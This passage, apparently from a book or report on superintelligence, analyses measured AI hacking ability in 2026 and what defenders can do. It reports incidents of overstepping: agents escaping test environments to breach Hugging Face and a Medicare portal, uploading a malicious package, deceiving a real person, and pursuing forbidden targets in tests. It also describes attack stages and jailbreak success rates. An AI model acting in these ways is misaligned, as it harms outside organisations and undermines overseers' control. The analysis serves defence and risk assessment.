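Accumulated culture may explain the threshold. One reader in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion argued that human intelligence is only slightly above the level needed to pass knowledge between generations, and that language and writing produced the rest of our abilities. The same reader thought that people of 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet, although their brains were much like ours. Another objected that Stone Age people had already spread across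 the planet, which chimpanzees never did. This suggests that raw ability mattered too, although the tools, clothing and fire that helped people spread were partly cultural.

The cultural explanation accounts for Davis's elephant, which cannot store what earlier elephants discovered. It also weakens Alexander's comparison, because lions cannot use rifles, whereas people can read an AI's published results, run its software and learn from its methods. Any lead the AI gained through knowledge would therefore shrink unless it kept that knowledge secret. But if humanity became powerful by accumulating knowledge, the most dangerous feature of an AI may be how quickly its copies can learn from one another, even if no single copy is a genius.

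### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Some limits come from physics. A signal at the speed of light takes about 67 milliseconds to go halfway round the Earth. To a mind 10,000 times faster than ours, that would feel like about 11 minutes, so copies on opposite sides of the planet could not think as a single mind.

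Missing information also limits what an AI can do. Reasoning can't reveal what nobody has measured, and in systems such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days. An AI trying to predict the course of a war or an election may face the same problem, however well it understands the people involved.

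Mathematics imposes limits too, but some are less certain than they seem. In October 2026, Lance Fortnow described a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had seemed to set one. Nobody will overturn the proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. But proofs of this kind concern the hardest cases, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often work well in practice.

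The known limits allow for abilities far beyond human ones, so they don't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate of 1800. In a contest with people, the limits most likely to matter are slow experiments and construction. An AI that designed a better factory in an afternoon would still have to wait for it to be built.

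## Hacking: finding flaws and carrying out attacks

An attack on a computer network usually goes through several stages, each of which takes a different skill. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists seven stages, which fit into five broader ones:

| Stage | What the attacker is trying to do | Skill it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn which computers, programs and people the target depends on | Patience, and an eye for the one thing out of place |
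| Entry | Get control of a first computer or account | Finding a flaw, obtaining a password or deceiving an employee |
| Gaining privileges | Turn an ordinary user's access into an administrator's | Detailed knowledge of how operating systems decide who may do what |
| Moving through the network | Get from the first computer to the ones that matter | Planning with an incomplete map |
| Reaching the goal | Copy, change or lock data, or take control of machines | Knowing what is valuable, and finishing before anyone intervenes |

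These stages often repeat. An attacker who reaches a second computer has to look round again, and may have few privileges there.

Several stages of an attack can depend on a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit, a working method of using it. But many attackers don't need an exploit because they can find a password that someone has left exposed.

A whole attack is harder than any one stage, partly because each step adds a small chance of failure or discovery. If each of 32 actions has a 2% chance of alerting a defender, the attacker completes them all unnoticed only about half the time.

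Attackers can often retry a failed step or look for another way round, but doing this well takes skill. They have to notice that the step failed, remember what they learned from it and decide which leads to drop.

Early AI agents were bad at searching a whole website for flaws. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security firm Irregular describes giving such agents nine hacking exercises. The agents solved all nine when they worked on one at a time, but they solved fewer when they had to search the whole site, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from one part of the site to another and seldom investigated a promising lead in depth.

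### Finding and exploiting flaws

OpenAI grades the dangerous abilities of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level in hacking if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical, real-world systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

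OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High", one level below "Critical". On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra, which was still in development. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence, which comes from Astra with the wider access OpenAI offers selected security professionals.

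Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a similar test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. All 20 became public only between June and August 2026.

On this newer test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. It scored 39.0%, by OpenAI's figures, or about eight of the 20 flaws. The drop from 100% may mean that Astra had seen solutions to the older flaws, or that the newer ones were harder. Either way, 39% is probably the better guide to how it would do with a flaw that became public last week. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an attack, although its task was to exploit flaws that people had already found.

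OpenAI's experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which have extra protection against attack. Astra combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that let it run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it found several flaws that together gave an ordinary user complete control.

These results are strong evidence of an ability to find and exploit zero-days, but they fall a little short of the "many" in OpenAI's condition, since the expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. The condition also requires the model to work without human help, which it did not do in those tests.

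Irregular ran broader tests on Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. The largest set, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws and gives the model a goal that testers can check. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
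| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Single tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Whole attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |

Astra never failed at the individual tasks in two of the three areas, but it failed at about two in five of the whole attacks. We would expect this gap if linking the stages together adds difficulty. Astra also had a higher success rate on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular had graded the challenges by predicted difficulty, so people's expectations are again an unreliable guide to what is difficult for an AI.

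One of the zero-days that Astra found for Irregular was in a widely used database system, and it let an attacker who could reach the database over a network run commands on its server. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission to read text messages change or delete them.

Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict OpenAI. The two may have meant different things by "hardened". When Astra broke into a browser component in Irregular's test, the testers had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, Astra would have needed another flaw to get through. In OpenAI's expert-led test, it got past the sandbox as well. Together, the results suggest that in September Astra could sometimes defeat strong protection, but not reliably.

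### Whole attacks

The best evidence on complete attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company with weak defences. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

The Last Ones is an AISI hacking range that takes 32 steps to complete. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the original Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed it in three of ten attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

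An attacker that had to get all 32 steps right the first time would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish 30% of attacks, and about 98.4% to finish 60%. So a model that becomes slightly more reliable at each step can complete twice as many attacks. This may be one reason AI hacking has seemed to improve so suddenly.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for the main business, network management, and research and development. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and administrators have a dedicated workstation.

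The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a network that AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team built to test whether a model could discover an attack route. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route deliberately included for attackers to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance.

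AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models succeeded in every completed run. The table combines figures from AISI's technical report, as given in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
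|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It succeeded in all twelve attempts, which rules out luck as the main explanation. It might still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in 20.

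AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools rather than only running existing hacking tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." In response, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

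Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company would be:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The range had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to signs of an intrusion.
- A fault in a router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the computers that faced outwards.
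- AISI had to turn off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

The router fault let the models largely skip the hard entry that AISI had planned, but they still gained privileges and moved through a hardened network. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what an AI could do once inside a network than of how easily it would get in.

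In other ways, the range was harder than many real networks, because it had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old computers, which are common weak points in companies. AISI also thought a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results. But most companies rely on cloud services, which the range did not include, so success on the range does not carry over directly to their networks.

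The absence of defenders is partly realistic. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA sent teams of human testers to attack two operators of critical infrastructure. The testers took control of the main network at both, and only one operator's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). An AI whose activity was easy to detect might also have succeeded against the other operator.

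Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The results include a complete attack on a hardened network starting from only a general goal, which the September evidence mostly lacked. The remaining doubt is how closely a simulated network with nobody monitoring it resembles the "hardened targets" in OpenAI's condition.

The working definition requires a comparison with people, but AISI's main results compare models only with one another. They do not show how many professional teams would have solved Zero Energy, or how quickly. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over a hardened browser using flaws it discovered itself, which very few people can do. It is very likely better than almost all of the world's 5.5 million security workers at finding and exploiting flaws. We do not know whether Astra is better than the few thousand best specialists,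 or a national intelligence agency.

Measuring further progress in hacking will take harder tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that models had become too capable for the usual tests. Zero Energy was one of the replacements, but once a model solves a cyber range every time, that range can no longer show how much better the next model is.

### Attacks on real systems

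In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each attack, while the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Booz Allen Hamilton treats this as the point when AI went from assisting hackers to doing the hacking itself.

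The amount of work the AI took over in the campaign was more impressive than the quality. The attackers got into only a few of their targets. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. An unreliable AI hacker can still be useful to a spy agency if it is cheap and can try many targets.

In the most serious incidents of 2026, nobody had ordered an attack on the victim. In the best known, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Booz Allen Hamilton, the AI discovered new vulnerabilities, got out of its test environment and entered a working company network, with no person directing the intrusion. This is stronger evidence of ability than the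 2025 campaign, because the agents had to link several stages of an attack on real systems that nobody had prepared for the test.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach is evidence of exceptional hacking skill only if the portal was hard to enter.

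Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but an error had left the models connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers could have downloaded it.

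AISI had its own incident, in which agents it was testing acted against real outside targets and, without any prompting, deceived a real person, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI has no models to sell, so its incident makes it less convincing that the companies' disclosures were a stunt to advertise how powerful their models were, as some commentators had wondered.

Most of the summer's intrusions did not require much skill. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, but mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The Hugging Face incident was the exception in a series that mainly showed how many real systems are easy to enter.

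Critics also objected to the phrase "rogue AI". They argued that testers who tell a model to hack should not be surprised when it hacks, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That is a fair point about what the models were trying to do, but the hacking required the same skills whether the models were disobeying or following a badly written instruction.

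The number of such incidents is a poor measure of hacking ability. OpenAI later built a test that placed tempting but forbidden targets around very hard hacking tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests that imitated the original conditions, while Astra, a much stronger hacker, never did. A more capable model may therefore cause fewer incidents, and a year without any would not show that AI had become worse at hacking.

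In late September, Alexander Martin of The Record wrote that nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the rise in AI's abilities. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported that by 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers were using agents with software originally designed for testing defences, often together with cheap open-weight models. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

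The hacking ability AISI measured in November goes well beyond what most attackers have used so far. The strongest hacking models have safeguards and restricted access, and a criminal who can break into a poorly protected company with a cheap model has little reason to look for a better one.

### From measured ability to superintelligent hacking

People who discuss superintelligent hackers usually expect them to attack many targets at once, act faster than people can respond, and exploit kinds of flaws that nobody has thought of. All three expectations go beyond what has been measured, some much further than others.

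Simultaneous attacks require the smallest advance, because copies of an AI can each attack a different network independently. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attacks, more than any human team could attempt in a few days. Even if real networks were so much harder that only one attack in 100 succeeded, the attacker would get into about 60 of them.

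Hacking campaigns that use AI agents already exist on a small scale. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Flaws in common software also make large campaigns easier, because an exploit for a widely used database may work against thousands of otherwise unrelated organisations. But if one victim notices the flaw and the software's maker issues a fix, the attacks on all the others may fail too.

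Predicting that a superintelligence could attack faster than people can respond requires more extrapolation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so it would finish before a company whose staff take a day to look into an alarm could respond, but not before one with people on watch all night. The median was 64% shorter than that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about ten weeks earlier. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though the change is clearly towards shorter runs.

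An AI that thought ten times as fast could finish a 15.4-hour attack in about an hour and a half if the attack were all thinking. But some of the time is probably spent waiting for computers to reply, programs to run or an administrator to log in. If waiting took up a tenth of the 15.4 hours, the faster AI would need nearly three hours, and even an infinitely fast one would need an hour and a half. Most organisations couldn't meet to discuss the attack in that time, but an automatic defence could still respond.

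Working faster can also make an attacker easier to detect, because doing a month's work in an hour creates a month's worth of suspicious activity in that hour. In Irregular's tests, Astra scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as its predecessor, which suggests that AI has improved least at avoiding detection. A superintelligence that met the working definition in every part of hacking would not have this weakness, but current models do. Zero Energy had no defenders to respond, so it could not measure how much the weakness would hinder them.

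There is hardly any direct evidence of AI finding entirely new kinds of flaw. The vulnerabilities that Astra found in the database and the browser component were both memory corruption, in which a program can be made to overwrite data it shouldn't, and programmers have known about this kind of mistake for decades. Finding a new example in heavily studied software is difficult, but it is different from discovering a kind of flaw that security specialists don't already know. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, has said that the danger comes "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because it can find long-tolerated flaws on an enormous scale, as quoted by Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

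There may still be kinds of flaw that nobody has discovered, as there were until recently. In January 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit the way processors save time by doing work before establishing whether it is needed. Chips had contained such weaknesses for about 20 years, even though thousands of capable engineers designed and studied processors during that time. An AI that can settle mathematical conjectures that defeated specialists for generations might well find another unknown kind of flaw. AI has already found a new attack on some forms of cryptography, and on Zero Energy the models devised their own techniques. However, new techniques can still rely on familiar kinds of weakness.

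Nobody knows how many kinds of flaw remain undiscovered, so nobody can calculate how much stronger a superintelligence would become by finding them. It could exploit only flaws that exist, and it would need a route to its target. Disconnecting a computer from every network removes the obvious routes, but Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that attackers have sometimes reached such computers through ingenuity or with somebody's help.

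## Hacking: what defenders can do against a stronger attacker

An AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the people who maintain the software, so better hacking ability helps both sides. Defenders have to protect every computer, program and password, because an attacker needs only one way in. But defenders own the code, so they can search it before release, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it from every attacker who knew about the flaw.

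Which side gains more from AI depends partly on the measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use "offense-defense balance" to refer to spending, damage, difficulty and several other things. If AI made break-ins twice as common but victims recovered in an hour instead of a week, attackers would gain when measured by the number of break-ins, and defenders would gain when measured by recovery time.

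### More effort on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws. In their simplest model, the defender's software contains a fixed number of flaws, N. Each side finds flaws at random, and the attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds one that the defender has missed:

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

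E[S] is the number of zero-days the attacker can expect. A and D are the efforts of the attacker and the defender, measured in the number of flaws each would expect to find. The first factor is how many flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share that the defender misses. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort, the model gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Attacker's zero-days |
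|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 300 | 70% | 210 |
| 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 900 | 10% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search at random and only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra searching mostly helps the attacker. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, further searching leaves the attacker with fewer that the defender has missed. If there were 1,000 flaws, even a much stronger attacker that found all of them would have only 100 zero-days against a defender that had found 900.

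The result assumes, among other things, that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers write new code every day. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated searching would decisively favour defence only if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. Counting zero-days also understates the danger when an attacker needs only one. If both sides found 99% of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker would still expect to have about ten that the defender had missed.

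Layers of protection help with that second problem, because an attack on a modern browser or phone usually has to exploit several flaws in a row. If an attacker has an independent 30% chance of holding a usable flaw in each of three layers, it can get through all three less than 3% of the time.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the model's favourable result for defenders assumes companies will invest in defence. A small manufacturer that spends nothing on security benefits from the right-hand side of the curve only through software that others have fixed.

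AI tools may tend to find the same flaws as one another, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap would help defenders by leaving the attacker with fewer zero-days. In the extreme case, if both sides ran the same model and it found flaws in the same order, an attacker that searched no harder than the defender would find only flaws the defender had also found.

A hacking contest in 2026 suggests that this overlap can be large. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the company's GPT-5.5 model found a flaw in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed it two days before the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, apparently because this single fix had ruined their plans, though this is only one case.

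### Nearly a thousand flaws in Linux

The largest published test of AI as a defender involves the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and all Android phones. In OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, the company describes an automatic process that finds flaws, proves that they are real and drafts fixes. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, and OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian report, explain the steps:

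1. Scout agents pick out the code most worth searching. They narrowed the kernel down to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the total.
2. Analyst agents read that code and flag suspicious logic.
3. Triage agents try to trigger each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine. They reproduced 1,724.
4. Exploit agents try to turn each flaw into an attack that works despite the kernel's standard protections. For 948 flaws, they produced one that gives an ordinary user complete control of the computer.
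5. Other agents draft fixes, and people check every exploit and every fix.

The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,279 for each of the 948 exploits. Hacking contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for one exploit of this kind, according to OpenNET. In June, OpenAI had reported 24 such exploits from an earlier search of the kernel, although that search may have been much smaller.

All 948 exploits require the attacker to have an account on the computer already, so they help an attacker gain privileges but not get in. Most also depend on parts of the kernel that a careful administrator can switch off. Only 21 of them, about 2%, worked in a stripped-down, hardened setting that Google uses for a hacking contest. That is still impressive, since contestants had demonstrated just 26 there in all of 2026. But the low success rate means that removing unneeded features can protect a computer from flaws nobody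 has found yet.

The first four steps would be equally useful to a criminal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up attacks, and this process is a clear example. A defender who spends $1.2 million can protect every Linux user, while an attacker who spends the same gets a stockpile of vulnerabilities that loses value with each fix. The defender gets more for the money, but only if people install the fixes.

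Defenders are also unlikely to have found most of the kernel's flaws. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) reports that the number discovered per release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 as people began searching with AI. If few flaws were left, more searching would turn up fewer. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) points out that most of those found are minor, often in old or obscure drivers.

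A rougher estimate comes from the overlap between the flaws OpenAI's model found and those other people found. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the model's finds were being publicly discussed. If other people had found those flaws independently, the rest of the world had found roughly a third of the flaws that OpenAI's model could find. On Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, more effort by everyone still helps attackers at that share. The true share would be lower if people tend to find the easy flaws first.

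### From a flaw to an installed fix

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. An attacker can keep exploiting the flaw on any computer that still runs the old version. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out this delay, because in the model a flaw stops being a zero-day as soon as the defender discovers it.

AI has made fixes much quicker to write, but people still have to approve them. In the June project, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits worked with OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects. They found hundreds of security issues, and the projects had accepted dozens of fixes by the time OpenAI reported the results. The engineers checked every finding by hand because the models produced many false alarms and the volunteers who maintain such software already had more reports than they could handle. Reviewing all 948 Linux fixes at two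 hours each would take one maintainer nearly a year of full-time work.

Acting quickly at this stage can keep a flaw from reaching most users. OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome, and its developers fixed three of them within days of when they were introduced. Fixing flaws that fast would meet Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition about new flaws, at least for well-funded software.

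Installing the fix is usually the slowest stage of repairing a flaw. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix was available to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8% were still open after a year, but mass attacks typically began within five days. These figures predate the hacking models of 2026, and Tech Monitor reported in 2025 that the NCSC expected AI to shorten the time attackers take even further.

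The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how much damage delays in installing fixes can do. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw 59 days earlier, yet the attack spread across some 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Martin reported in November that, according to the NCSC's annual review, even hackers with government backing often use flaws for which a fix already exists.

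Old and industrial equipment takes longest to update. A cloud company can update its servers overnight, but a factory may have to stop production to update a controller, and a hospital scanner may need new safety tests afterwards. Some manufacturers have gone out of business, so nobody will write fixes for their equipment. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, lists high costs, missing skills, cultural barriers and divided responsibilities as reasons public bodies keep old systems. It adds that AI cannot modernise these systems by itself, and that mistakes could do serious harm.

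A wave of fixes can even make such equipment less safe. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the fix changed, and so where the flaw was. Exploiting a flaw in a known place takes far less skill than discovering one. OpenAI's Linux project will therefore protect people who install its fixes, but it will also give attackers hundreds of new hints for attacking people who don't.

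The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* asks organisations to get ready for a surge of security fixes. After GPT-6.2 Astra solved the British government's hardest hacking range, the agency went further and, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, told companies to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. Cutting connections is the more realistic advice for a factory whose controllers nobody can update.

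### Defending a live network

AI is less useful for running a defence than for repairing code. Martin reported two reasons that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, gave in September. The first is that an attacking AI can tell whether its exploit worked, but a defending AI often can't tell whether it has made a network safer. The second is that a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a bad defensive move can shut down the company it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each defensive action and answer for it.

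The Linux project went so well partly because software repair has a clear test, which is whether an exploit that worked before the fix fails afterwards. Chismon's argument applies much more to decisions such as whether to disconnect a hospital's booking system because of a suspicious login.

Waiting for a person to respond is risky when the attacker is fast. Suppose an attacker must get past five barriers and, at each one, outrun a detector that would end the attack. If the two are equally fast on average, the attacker wins each race half the time and gets through all five barriers about 3% of the time. If the attacker becomes twice as fast and wins two races in three, it gets through about 13% of the time. The defender would then need nine barriers to bring the risk back to about 3%.

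*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds the same sensitivity to relative speed in a more detailed model. But it also notes that defenders can slow an attack by limiting how fast data leaves the network, locking an account after several wrong passwords, or requiring a person's approval before a risky action. An attacker that thinks ten times faster still has to wait just as long for an administrator's approval.

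The NCSC still expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage", because they own the network, can put sensors in it and decide what counts as normal. It adds in its annual review that this advantage "is not a given" and requires money and discipline. This is consistent with Chismon's pessimism, because he was describing how defenders can use AI now. The British government is spending £60 million on the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. An earlier trial of AI on live government systems found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

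The same review calls it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals. If so, the organisations most at risk are those that criminals and foreign governments already attack.

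### The head start

AI companies have tried to give defenders time by letting them use the strongest hacking models first. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and security companies, the first time an AI company had done this with a new model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI later restricted Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and said wider access for defensive work would follow.

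Everyone else gets a version with imperfect safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of tricks for obtaining forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and can block suspicious users, so it may stop an attacker before the tenth attempt. The safeguards also hinder honest security work by people who are unlikely to be on a list of vetted experts, such as a small charity's only technician.

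Restrictions on a model stop mattering once anyone can download one of similar ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimates that this takes six to seven months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the gap in general ability at only about three months for the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and about six for the best American one. Epoch's figure is the better guide here because it concerns hacking.

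GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. With a lag of six to seven months, anyone could download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra by about April 2027, and one that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra by about June. If hacking followed Raschka's shorter lag, the dates would be December 2026 and February 2027. Defenders with early access get somewhat longer, since their head start begins before the public release. But someone could steal a closed model's weights and end that head start immediately.

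A six-month head start is enough to protect a well-run company. At the pace Verizon measured, most organisations would have installed a fix by then. But 8% of flaws are still open after a year, so if a flaw affects a million computers, 80,000 would remain unpatched. The head start also applies only to flaws that defenders find and fix during those months. Other developers are searching too, and TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source software.

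### What intelligence alone cannot do

Some defences don't depend on being cleverer than the attacker. The simplest is to disconnect a computer from every network. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz used four zero-days in Windows, but it also needed a way to reach the plant's isolated machines, probably an infected USB stick. A superintelligence could write better malware than Stuxnet, but it would still need a physical way to get that malware onto isolated machines.

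Another defence is software with a mathematical proof that it does what its designers specified. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009). A computer checked the proof that the code always follows its specification. The proof rules out whole families of flaws, including the memory errors that Astra exploited elsewhere, so no attacker, however intelligent, can find flaws of those kinds in the code.

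An attacker can still look for flaws in the assumptions behind a proof. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as described, and the Spectre flaws of 2018 showed that processors can leak secrets while running correct programs. The specification can also be wrong. If it allows any employee to read the payroll, software proved to meet it will let a thief with an employee's password read the payroll.

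Little software has been proved correct because the proofs take so much skilled work. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and Linux is roughly 4,600 times as long. At the same rate, proving Linux correct would take about 92,000 person-years, and this estimate is optimistic because Linux wasn't designed to be proved correct. But if an AI copy could do the work of 42 people, as in the earlier example, about 2,200 copies could do that work in a year. AI is best at proofs that a computer can check, so this may be where much better AI helps defenders most. People would still have to decide what the specification should say.

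Sound encryption is the third barrier. A common key length is 128 bits, which gives 2^128 possible keys. A machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and being more intelligent would not make it guess any faster. An attacker can avoid this by stealing the key or by reading the message before the sender encrypts it. To break the encryption itself, it has to find a mathematical shortcut.

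Almost all the encryption in use lacks a proof that there is no shortcut for breaking it. Cryptographers trust a method because capable people have tried for years to break it and failed. That evidence is weaker than a proof, and it looks weaker still now that AI has solved other problems that generations of specialists had failed to solve.

### The cryptography results of 2026

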